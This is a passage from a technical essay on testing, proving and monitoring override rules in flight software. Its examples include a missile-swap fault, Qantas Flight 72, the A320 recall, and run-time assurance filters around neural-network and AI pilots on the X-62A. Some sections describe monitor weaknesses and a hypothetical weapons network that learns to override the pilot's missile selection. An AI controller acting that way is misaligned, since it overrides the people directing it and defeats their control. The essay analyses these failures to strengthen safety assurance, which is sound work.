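A tester would not need nearly that long to see a live missile launch in place of a practice one. Suppose the software fires the selected missile if its view is clear, and otherwise fires from the first clear station that holds a working missile of either kind. Suppose also that the tester picks cases at random, with all states equally likely and independent. The selected station then holds a blocked practice missile in one test out of eight. Each of the other seven stations has a one-in-four chance of holding a clear, working missile, so at least one of them does with probability 1 − (3/4)⁷, or about 87 percent. The first one the software finds is live half the time:

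1/8 × 0.87 × 1/2 ≈ 0.054

About 5 percent of random tests would fire a live missile instead of a practice one. At one test a minute, the tester would first see this after about 20 minutes on average. If only one of the four arming modes allowed a launch, the average wait would still be about 75 minutes.

Real test plans are rarely random, though. A team might load only practice weapons in the laboratory and only live ones on the firing range. The software would then never have to choose between the two kinds, no matter how many tests the team ran.

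A tester can also watch the live missile launch and record a pass, because the specification allowed it. The specification is usually the *test oracle*, which is whatever a tester uses to judge whether a result is right or wrong.

A computer that simulates a million cases a second could run all 537 million in nine minutes. Nobody could judge that many results by eye, so the team would need an oracle that a computer can apply. They could use the constraint from the hazard analysis, which says that no live missile may leave the aircraft when the pilot has selected a practice missile. If every arming mode allowed a launch, the software would violate that constraint in 29,075,456 cases.

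This exhaustive test is possible because the result depends only on the current state of the stations and switches. Many override rules also depend on what happened earlier, such as how long one sensor has disagreed with the others, and there are too many possible histories to test them all.

### What code coverage measures

When a team cannot test everything, it needs a way to judge whether it has tested enough. DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, requires testers to measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code their tests have run. The required coverage increases with the harm a failure could cause. At one level, the tests must run every statement in the code. At the next level up, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. For software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the tests must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage*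 (MC/DC) by showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the code contains the decision "if the selected missile is unusable and the other is usable, fire the other". Three tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Selected missile unusable | Other missile usable | Software fires the other missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
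| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition, and tests 1 and 3 only in the second. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The team could run all three tests with live missiles and reach 100 percent coverage. Nothing would prompt anyone to load a practice missile, because the code has no condition that checks for one. When a requirement is missing, the code for it is missing too, so a coverage tool can't measure it. If the programmers had included the condition "both known to be live" from the repaired decision table, MC/DC would have required a fourth test in which that condition was false.

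Coverage is better at exposing rules that nobody asked for. Under DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements and then look for code that those tests never ran. If a programmer added the missile-swapping rule without a requirement, as Leveson's version of the story suggests, the tests would probably have missed its code, and somebody would have had to explain why it was there. In the version by Alberico and colleagues, a requirement covered the rule, so the tests would have run its code and the coverage results would have looked normal.

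### Testing combinations of factors

*Combinatorial testing* chooses tests by their inputs instead of by the code. It relies on the observation that most failures need only a few factors to coincide. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo published the best-known data in 2004, from failure reports on several kinds of software. The table gives the share of failures that involved no more than a certain number of factors:

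| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of these systems was a weapon or a flight control computer. The data also leave out failures that nobody noticed, which may well have required more factors to coincide.

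On the aircraft with eight stations, a team could treat the state of each station as one factor, the pilot's selection as a ninth and the arming mode as a tenth. The fault then depends on a combination of only three factors. For instance, it could occur when the pilot selects station 3, station 3 holds a blocked practice missile, and station 1 holds a live missile with a clear view. A well-chosen set of 512 tests covers every combination of values for any three of the ten factors. No smaller set could, because three factors with eight values each have 8³ = 512 combinations. At one test a minute, the team would finish in under nine hours.

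If the missile launches in only one arming mode, four factors have to coincide, and testing every combination of their values takes at least 8⁴ = 4,096 tests, or almost three days. The number of factors also depends on how the team defines them. If it lists what a station holds and whether its view is clear as separate factors, the same fault involves five factors even without the arming mode, and a team that tests only pairs of factors could easily miss it.

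### The limits of statistical testing

Flight control software takes in new sensor readings many times a second, and its output depends on earlier readings too. A team can run such software under realistic conditions and estimate how often it fails. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, the team needs a run so long that software with that rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of getting through it:

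e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ 3/λ (approximately)

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the test must run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years.

Civil aviation commonly sets its limit for catastrophic failures at one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure excludes software faults, but an aircraft that depends on its software can hardly meet the limit unless the software does too.

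Engineers have looked for shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program's chance of failure during a ten-hour flight would fall to one in a billion after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

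Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, and those that remain cause failures less and less often. In tests of a command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

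Another shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. The low failure rate calculated for this design assumes that the versions fail independently. Experiments found that they do not, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Butler and Finelli add that confirming independence at the required level would take the same impossible amount of testing.

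A good record gives less assurance than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini's formula applies to a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing and about which nothing else is known. The chance that it will run another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million hours is about 0.1 percent. The same reasoning applies to a company's methods. If all ten of its earlier projects met their safety targets, the estimated chance that the next one will is 11/12, or 92 percent.

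### Replies to the statistical argument

These limits apply less to rules that act rarely. The software in the missile case has to choose a missile only when the pilot pulls the trigger, and a simulator can run thousands of trigger pulls a second. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one pull in a million goes wrong, a team needs about three million pulls without an error. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish extremely low failure rates for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests. They say a flight control system is not one of these, because it receives ten or more inputs a second.

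Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defense laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a team can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such numbers, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process because its writers had no confidence in the results, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

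Looking back almost 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe two groups of critics. Some engineers they respect reject probabilities for design errors as a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. Others use the statistical argument to defend current practice. They say that since nobody can demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, regulators are right to approve software based on how its makers developed it. Littlewood and Strigini answer that good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable product, and that the two groups cannot settle their disagreement without asking which practices make accidents less likely.

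They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the test oracle recognizes a failure. In the missile case, a faulty oracle would have recorded all three million simulated trigger pulls as passes.

### The two spikes on Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. This injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the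 nose down again, less violently.

One of the aircraft's three air data units had begun to send out *spikes*, brief false values, probably because it attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The flight control computers had a filter for spikes in the angle of attack. ATSB explains how it worked:

- The computers compared the readings from the three units 25 times a second. If one reading stayed too far from the middle one for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
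- They normally used the average of readings 1 and 2, and limited how fast this value could change.
- If reading 1 or 2 jumped too far from the middle reading, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the current average of readings 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with anything or limiting the change. Then they went back to normal.

The filter handled a single spike, a lasting jump or a steady drift. But it let through a second spike that was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out, if the first spike had lasted less than a second. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator with a true angle of attack of 2.3° and a false one of 50.6°, which average about 26°, far above the stall angle. Two protections together moved the elevators by 10°, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's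 pitch.

Airbus introduced the faulty step while fixing an earlier problem. It had first copied the A320's filter, which had no 1.2-second hold. It redesigned the filter after a test flight in December 1991, when the two sensors on one side of an A340 were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the other side. Its engineers thought 1.2 seconds was the longest an aircraft could safely rely on an old value while maneuvering, so they made the computers accept a new value at that point. According to EASA, a regulator would not normally have looked closely at such a change.

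The redesign went through reviews, simulations, tests and a new safety assessment. The assessment identified the danger of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it found was two air data units being wrong at once. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The supplier's failure analysis did not list repeated spikes. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but both teams worked from the same specification.

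A rough calculation suggests that random testing could have found the fault without much difficulty, provided each test included two spikes, since a single spike could not trigger it. Suppose a tester injects two spikes of 0.4 seconds each, the second at a random moment in the minute after the first. The second spike gets through if it starts between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after the first, which happens in about one test out of 150. A few hundred such tests would probably have exposed the fault, and the tester would have recognized it because a violent dive in level flight is plainly wrong.

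Experience in service could not have revealed the fault much sooner. The A330 and A340 flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and this was the only such accident. Even without the accident, that record would only have supported a claim that such failures happen at most about once in nine million hours. Regulators allow an event of this severity up to once in ten million hours, so the ATSB found the record acceptable. Airbus had a stricter target of once in a billion hours. If the aircraft had met that target, the chance of one or more such events in 28 million hours would have been about 3 percent.

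Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold. The new software also checks whether a unit's reading is oscillating and, if so, ignores that unit for the rest of the flight, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*.

### The A320 recall of 2025

A later recall also followed a change meant to make an aircraft safer. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself near Tampa. According to preliminary data in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the movement lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) took over from another. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries.

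On November 28, Airbus warned that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). According to Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), one type of ELAC hardware was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, it could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions on the same hardware did not have the problem, so airlines had to reinstall the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus estimated three hours of work per aircraft.

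Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists what L104 added. After certain failures, the A320's flight controls drop to a simpler mode with fewer protections. L104 limited how far pilots could raise the nose in that mode, and it kept other protections working after some double failures. It also added a check for abnormally low speed at liftoff, and changes to stop sideways vibration from disabling both ailerons or causing the computers to reject two motion sensors. These additions were meant to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. L104 was an attempt to improve the protections, as was the look-ahead term that contributed to the Bilbao accident.

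It is not clear which of these additions caused the weakness. EASA (2026) describes "a susceptibility introduced by a software update" without naming a function. Two contributors to the SystemSafety mailing list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* speculated about the cause. Ladkin (2025) suggested that L104 might take some action under a condition that corrupted data could falsely satisfy, or that the hardware might differ as well. The other contributor guessed that the programmers had not protected the data used by a new function, for instance by storing three copies of it.

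The sun's role is also disputed. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings* points out that solar radiation was unusually low that day. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from a solar research center, still considers a high-energy particle flipping a bit in the computer's memory the most likely explanation. Both can be right, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system reach cruising altitude even when the sun is quiet. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

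After changing software, engineers usually repeat old tests to check that they haven't broken anything that worked before. These tests would probably not reveal a vulnerability to corrupted memory, because the test computer's memory is intact. To find one, testers have to flip bits on purpose while the software runs, and repeat this for each new function, since the old tests don't cover it.

### Model checking

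When a rule depends on earlier events, a *model checker* can do what the nine-minute simulation did for the missile rule. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and the events that lead from one state to another. The checker starts from the initial state, applies every possible event, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no new ones. If any state violates a property the engineers specified, the checker prints the sequence of events that led to it.

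Model checking would have suited the filter on the Qantas aircraft. At 25 readings a second, the 1.2-second hold lasts 30 readings. If each reading can be either normal or a spike, there are 2³⁰ possible sequences, or about a billion. But a simplified model needs to track only how far the hold has run and how long the reading has been wrong, which gives fewer than 1,000 states. A model checker could explore those almost instantly and print the pattern of two spikes. But the engineers would have had to let the sensor in the model go wrong at any moment, not only in the ways on the supplier's list.

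John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used a model checker to look for surprises in the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. He started with an event from a NASA simulator study. The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain entered that altitude, which armed the autopilot to *capture* it, or level off there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to capture mode. A moment later the captain turned the vertical speed wheel, which put the autopilot back into a plain climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

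The capture had in fact armed, but arming ended when the capture mode began:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Will the aircraft level off? | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot enters 5,000 feet | Climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot turns the vertical speed wheel | Climb | No | No | Yes |

If the captain had turned the wheel a few seconds earlier, the autopilot would have changed its rate of climb and still leveled off. The same action had a different effect because the software had changed modes by itself.

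Rushby wrote one model of the autopilot and a much simpler one of the pilot's understanding, in which entering an altitude means that the aircraft will level off there. He then used a model checker to test whether the two models always agree about whether it will level off, and it found the sequence of events in which they disagree. Designers could use the same method to find rules that crews need to be told about before any pilot encounters them in flight.

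The method has weak points. Rushby knew about the incident before building the models, so the result shows that a model checker can find this kind of surprise, but it doesn't show how many it would find in an unfamiliar autopilot. The model of the pilot was also an assumption, and real pilots may understand the autopilot better or worse. Every added variable multiplies the number of states, so engineers have to simplify. They might replace the exact altitude with "far from the target", "close" and "there", which can hide a fault that depends on the exact altitude.

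### Theorem proving

Speed, height and time vary continuously, so a program cannot list all their values. A *theorem prover* works with formulas instead. People supply the main ideas of a proof, and the program checks every step. A well-known use in aviation was on ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS II collision-avoidance system. ACAS X looks up its advice to pilots in large tables that a computer calculated in advance by weighing the risk of collision against the drawbacks of needless alerts. Engineers cannot tell whether the advice is safe by reading the tables.

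A simplified calculation shows what there is to prove. Two aircraft are level at the same height and will meet in t seconds. One pilot follows advice to climb, accelerating upward at a quarter of g (about 8 feet per second squared) to a climb rate of 25 feet per second, or 1,500 feet per minute. If v is the climb rate and a the acceleration, the height gained by the time they meet is

v × t − v² / (2a) = 25t − 39 feet

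This holds once the pilot has reached the full climb rate, after about three seconds. The aircraft will be more than 100 feet apart for every t greater than about 5.6 seconds, including values between test cases. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the limit rises to 10.6 seconds.

In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published proofs of this kind for ACAS X. For each type of advice, they worked out the distances, heights and speeds at which a pilot who followed it would avoid a collision, and used a theorem prover to check the reasoning. They then compared these safe ranges with the tables of a version still under development, and found cases where it gave advice outside the safe range.

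A conflict showed the developers where to look for bad advice, although in some cases the two aircraft may already have been too close for any advice to be safe. The proofs assumed that the other aircraft would not change course unexpectedly and that the pilot would follow the advice with a certain acceleration, so they do not cover a pilot who ignores it.

### Leveson's objection and the answer to it

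In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (2020), Leveson argues against relying on proof for safety. In passages quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models". She adds that nobody has a complete mathematical model of a complex physical system.

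Much of this is right. If one model is the missile software and the other is the requirement to fire the "best" weapon, a proof that they agree would have certified the behavior that caused the accident as correct. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. A structural engineer can allow for an imperfect model by making a beam thicker, but software has no obvious equivalent. A proof about L104 that assumed intact memory would have held, but a flipped bit could still have moved the elevators.

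However, engineers can choose which two models to compare, and the comparison can reveal an unsafe requirement if the second model comes from the hazard analysis rather than from the people who wrote the rule. If they check the missile software against the constraint from the hazard analysis, the proof fails and exposes the swap. The ACAS X team likewise compared the tables with a separate model of how aircraft move, not with the method that had produced them.

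The model does not have to be complete either. The calculation for the climbing aircraft needs only a minimum acceleration and a maximum delay, and it holds for every pilot who does at least that well. Engineers can then measure whether real pilots meet those limits. A National Academies report on dependable software recommends giving much more prominence to such assumptions about the software's surroundings and stating explicitly what the software must guarantee. For the missile software, one such assumption would be that the ground crew has entered every missile correctly.

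Leveson's objection also applies to testing, since a test oracle is also a model of what should happen. A proof at least covers every case in its model. Proofs can do more now than in 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they could not give nearly complete assurance for any known class of software. In 2009, a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires, assuming the hardware works correctly.

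The practical value of a proof is harder to judge. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

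## Replacing the commands of learned controllers

The tests and proofs described so far all start from a rule somebody wrote, but a *neural network* has no such rules to read. Its behavior comes from thousands or millions of weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the network does well on examples or in a simulator.

Such a network can be part of an override in two ways. It can give the commands, while a simple written rule replaces the unsafe ones. Alternatively, a human can give the commands and the network can replace, limit or ignore them, although the rule it follows is not written in any specification or line of code.

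### A checked monitor around an unchecked controller

Engineers call the arrangement with a written rule *run-time assurance*: a simple, checked monitor replaces the commands of a complex controller when they would be unsafe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

- The *primary controller* flies the mission. It can be a neural network or a human pilot.
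- The *monitor* predicts whether the aircraft is about to break a limit.
- The *backup controller* has a safe action ready, such as a level turn.
- The *switching condition* determines when the backup takes over.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance works this way, with the pilot as the primary controller.

The monitor must check whether the aircraft can stay within its limits, not only whether it is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. One common method therefore tests each command before the aircraft carries it out. The computer calculates where the command would put the aircraft a moment later and simulates the backup maneuver from there. If the simulated aircraft reaches a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as a circle at constant height, without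 breaking a limit, the computer allows the command. Otherwise it starts the backup maneuver, which should still work because the previous command passed the same test.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies a weakness in this method. The monitor judges the intended action only by whether the backup maneuver would be safe. Suppose a network is about to fly an aircraft up and over a ridge with plenty of room, and the backup is a level turn. If a level turn begun during the climb would hit the ridge, the monitor blocks the climb even though it was safe.

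The designer must also choose when the backup returns control to the network. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, and the network keeps giving the same bad command, control can switch rapidly back and forth between the two. A *latched* design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, for instance until a human has looked at the problem.

### The least-change filter

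A filter that alters the command as little as possible avoids most of this abrupt switching. Let h be the distance to the safety limit and α a number the designer chooses. Of all the commands the aircraft can carry out, the filter picks the one closest to the original that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the distance changes, and it is negative when the aircraft is approaching the limit. The permitted speed of approach decreases as the distance decreases and reaches zero at the limit.

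Suppose an aircraft is flying 100 feet above the lowest height it may reach, and α is 0.1 per second. The network commands a descent of 30 feet per second. The filter allows at most 0.1 × 100 = 10 feet per second, so the aircraft descends at that rate. At 50 feet above the minimum height, the filter allows 5 feet per second. At 300 feet or more above it, the filter would leave the network's command unchanged.

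A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply. With α at 0.5, an aircraft descending at 30 feet per second would keep that rate until it was 60 feet above the floor, and would then have to slow its descent five times as hard.

The filter also needs an acceptable command to pick. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition that, at every point within the limits, at least one command the aircraft can carry out must satisfy the inequality. Designers have to show before flight that this condition holds.

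The "closest" permitted command is easy to define for descent rates but not for weapons. If a filter compared weapon stations by their numbers, the nearest permitted command to "fire station 3" might be "fire station 4". If station 3 held a practice missile and station 4 a live one, the filter would fire the live one, repeating the missile case. A better backup for a blocked launch command is to fire nothing.

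### Wrong distances and slow aircraft

The filter can only use the distance it measures. Suppose the altimeter in the example reads 80 feet too high. An aircraft 100 feet above the floor appears to be 180 feet above it, and the filter allows a descent of 18 feet per second. About eight seconds later the aircraft goes through the floor, still descending at 8 feet per second, and gradually levels off 80 feet below it. The measured values satisfy the inequality the whole time. Designers can subtract the largest likely error from every reading, but then the aircraft can't use that much of the airspace above the floor.

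The example also assumed that the aircraft can change its descent rate instantly. With α at 0.5, the filter first acts on an aircraft descending at 30 feet per second when it is 60 feet above the floor. If the aircraft can slow its descent by at most 8 feet per second each second, stopping takes 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 feet, so it stops 4 feet above the floor. If the controls also take one second to respond, the aircraft descends another 30 feet before it starts to slow, and it stops 26 feet below the floor.

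A better filter includes the stopping distance in h:

h = height above the floor − v² / (2a)

where v is the rate of descent and a is how quickly the aircraft can slow it. At 100 feet, this version treats any descent faster than 40 feet per second as already unsafe, even before allowing for delay. The designer still has to know a, which changes with the aircraft's speed, weight and damage. Any guarantee the filter offers therefore applies to a model of the aircraft, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

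### A hazard analysis of a neural network wingman

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues used STPA to look for such problems before anyone built the system. They analyzed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. The network learns by trial and error in a simulator.

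The network has three safeguards. A least-change filter keeps the wingman away from the leader and inside the permitted airspace. An envelope monitor tracks quantities such as angle of attack, speed and g-load, and gives control to a human safety pilot on board the wingman if any of these exceeds its limit. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

The analysts listed six hazards. The aircraft might come too close to another aircraft or the ground, go out of control, leave its airspace, or maneuver violently enough to hurt the pilot or damage itself. It might also lose the test data or fail to carry out the planned test.

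Many of the dangerous scenarios came from the safeguards:

| What goes wrong | Possible cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends an unsafe command | A faulty position report | Check that readings are plausible and tell the pilot if they are not |
| The aircraft takes up the wrong speed | The filter sends feet per second to a unit that expects knots | Make both use the same units |
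| The filter's command arrives too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Require the filter to finish within part of the slot |
| The filter sends no safe command | None exists | Alert the pilot |
| The filter sends no safe command | Someone switched it off and on again after the aircraft had broken a limit | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
| The pilot does not realize that the aircraft needs a pilot's control | The envelope monitor displays the wrong status | Correct the error or follow a contingency plan |

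The unit error alone could be severe. A command for 500 feet per second, read as 500 knots, would call for about 844 feet per second.

The safeguards can also interfere with each other. If the filter avoids the leader with a turn that exceeds the envelope monitor's limits, the monitor ends the test and gives the safety pilot control in the middle of an evasive maneuver. The analysts therefore required the filter to stay within the monitor's limits, but did not specify how large a margin it needs.

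Some of the remedies are new override rules. If the network sends nothing, the filter uses the network's last command, and if there is none, it assumes the aircraft should continue its current maneuver. These defaults need the same scrutiny as the drag setting that nearly killed someone on the F/A-18 flight.

Many of the remedies depend on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window when a position report is wrong, but an operational wingman would have no pilot on board. Partly for this reason, Hobbs and colleagues limit their analysis to a proof-of-concept test. They describe the detailed requirements as work in progress. Their analysis shows that monitors introduce hazards of their own, but they did not compare their results with another method's, so the number of hazards they missed is unknown.

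### A filter in flight

One of the two test aircraft they considered was the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight software. A related filter flew on it in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights with 14 test scenarios, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, g-load and position.

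Their filter, called Guardrails, does not solve for the least change. That calculation requires working out how h responds to every part of the aircraft's motion, which takes too much computing for a realistic aircraft model. Guardrails blends the pilot's command with a backup turn instead:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The share λ given to the backup rises to 1 at the limit, and β sets how quickly. The earlier example can be reworked with an invented β of 0.01 per foot and a backup that holds height. At 100 feet the backup would get a 37 percent share, so a commanded descent of 30 feet per second would become about 19. At 300 feet the descent would become 28.5, although no change was necessary there. Singletary and colleagues likewise found that Guardrails began to act relatively far from the height limit.

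The aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling and never crossed the boundary of its airspace. The g-load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. When the pilot kept pushing toward a height limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as control shifted between the two commands. A stronger blend would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

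The model behind these results treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and sets the angle of attack to zero. It also omits speed control, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly while Guardrails enforced the other limits. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. All 14 tests succeeded, which is encouraging, but if the tests were all alike, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 19 percent.

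Those tests did not use a neural network. The closest published example is in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), where a network controlled a detailed simulation of the X-62A under a filter of the same family. A filter works the same way whatever the source of a command, so a hostile human pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a bad network. But a network could change its commands many times a second, which a human pilot cannot do, and that might make the bobbing worse.

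### AI pilots on the X-62A

Networks that grew out of a program by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have flown the X-62A in other tests. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that the best program in DARPA's 2020 simulated dogfights beat an expert human pilot, and that developers later loaded such software onto the X-62A. Dogfight tests against an F-16 with a human pilot began in 2023 (El Cronista, *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*). In May 2024 the aircraft pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

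Until recently, test teams simulated much of what the AI pilots sensed. In April 2026 the software used a live infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the software made 27 intercepts in eight flights and that integrating it and testing it on the ground took three months.

The same month, the Test Pilot School ran a second program that tested another company's AI pilot and "enhanced safety rules" to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which carries the school's announcement, doesn't explain how the rules work, how often they acted or whether they ever acted wrongly. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that a human safety pilot was also aboard,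 as on all the X-62A's test flights. The 27 intercepts are therefore evidence that the software can do the task, but little evidence of how safe it would be with nobody on board to take over.

That matters for *collaborative combat aircraft*, uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, puts the planned fleet at more than a thousand. It also lists what the X-62A had not yet covered: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. The April 2026 flights addressed the first. By August the Air Force was nearing a possible choice of companies for the program's second stage, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice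 Air-To-Air Intercepts*. I found no public description of the safety monitors on these aircraft.

### Override rules that nobody wrote

A written monitor covers only part of a network's behavior. The Have Leash design also has *soft safety constraints*, such as staying out of the turbulent wake behind the leader. The training program lowers the network's score for breaking one, but the filter does not enforce them.

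Suppose the leader orders the wingman to a position on the far side of the wake. The wingman might cross the wake, take a long way round or hang back, depending on how the network's penalty for entering the wake compared with its reward for arriving. The designers chose both numbers but did not specify how the wingman should respond to such an order. If it hangs back, the network has in effect inhibited the command.

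Worse, a weapons network could learn to override the pilot's choice of missile. For example, a network might receive the pilot's selection and the state of each missile and then choose which one to fire. If its trainers reward it for hitting targets in a simulator where every missile is live, it could learn to fire whichever missile has the clearest view, and the pilot's selection might have almost no effect on its choice. The network would then contain the missile-swapping rule, although no programmer wrote it and no specification mentioned it.

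The usual ways of finding hidden rules would be of little help. Nobody wrote the rule as a derived requirement, so there is none to report to the safety assessors. Coverage measurement would not expose the rule either. Software that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds in the same order for every input, so a handful of tests can run almost every line.

Testers can still check whether the network's behavior follows the rule. As with any other missile software, they can run the network through simulated trigger pulls and check the results against the constraint from the hazard analysis. They can also run each case twice, changing only the label on one missile from "live" to "practice". If the network's output never changes, it probably doesn't use the label. Even millions of simulated trigger pulls without a violation would be evidence only for situations like those in the simulator.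 A retrained network has different weights, so the team would have to repeat the tests.

Proofs are possible for small networks. Researchers working on a version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft used 45 neural networks to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published a program called Reluplex, which can either prove that such a network satisfies a given property for every input in a range or produce a counterexample. They proved several properties, including some about when the network must not advise a turn, and found one property that a network violated.

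Those networks had only five inputs and 300 internal units each. Their correct advice was also fairly clear, because they imitated an existing table. A network that flies a dogfight or interprets a leader's orders has no such table, and someone must still think of the property to prove about it.

### Aviation standards for machine learning

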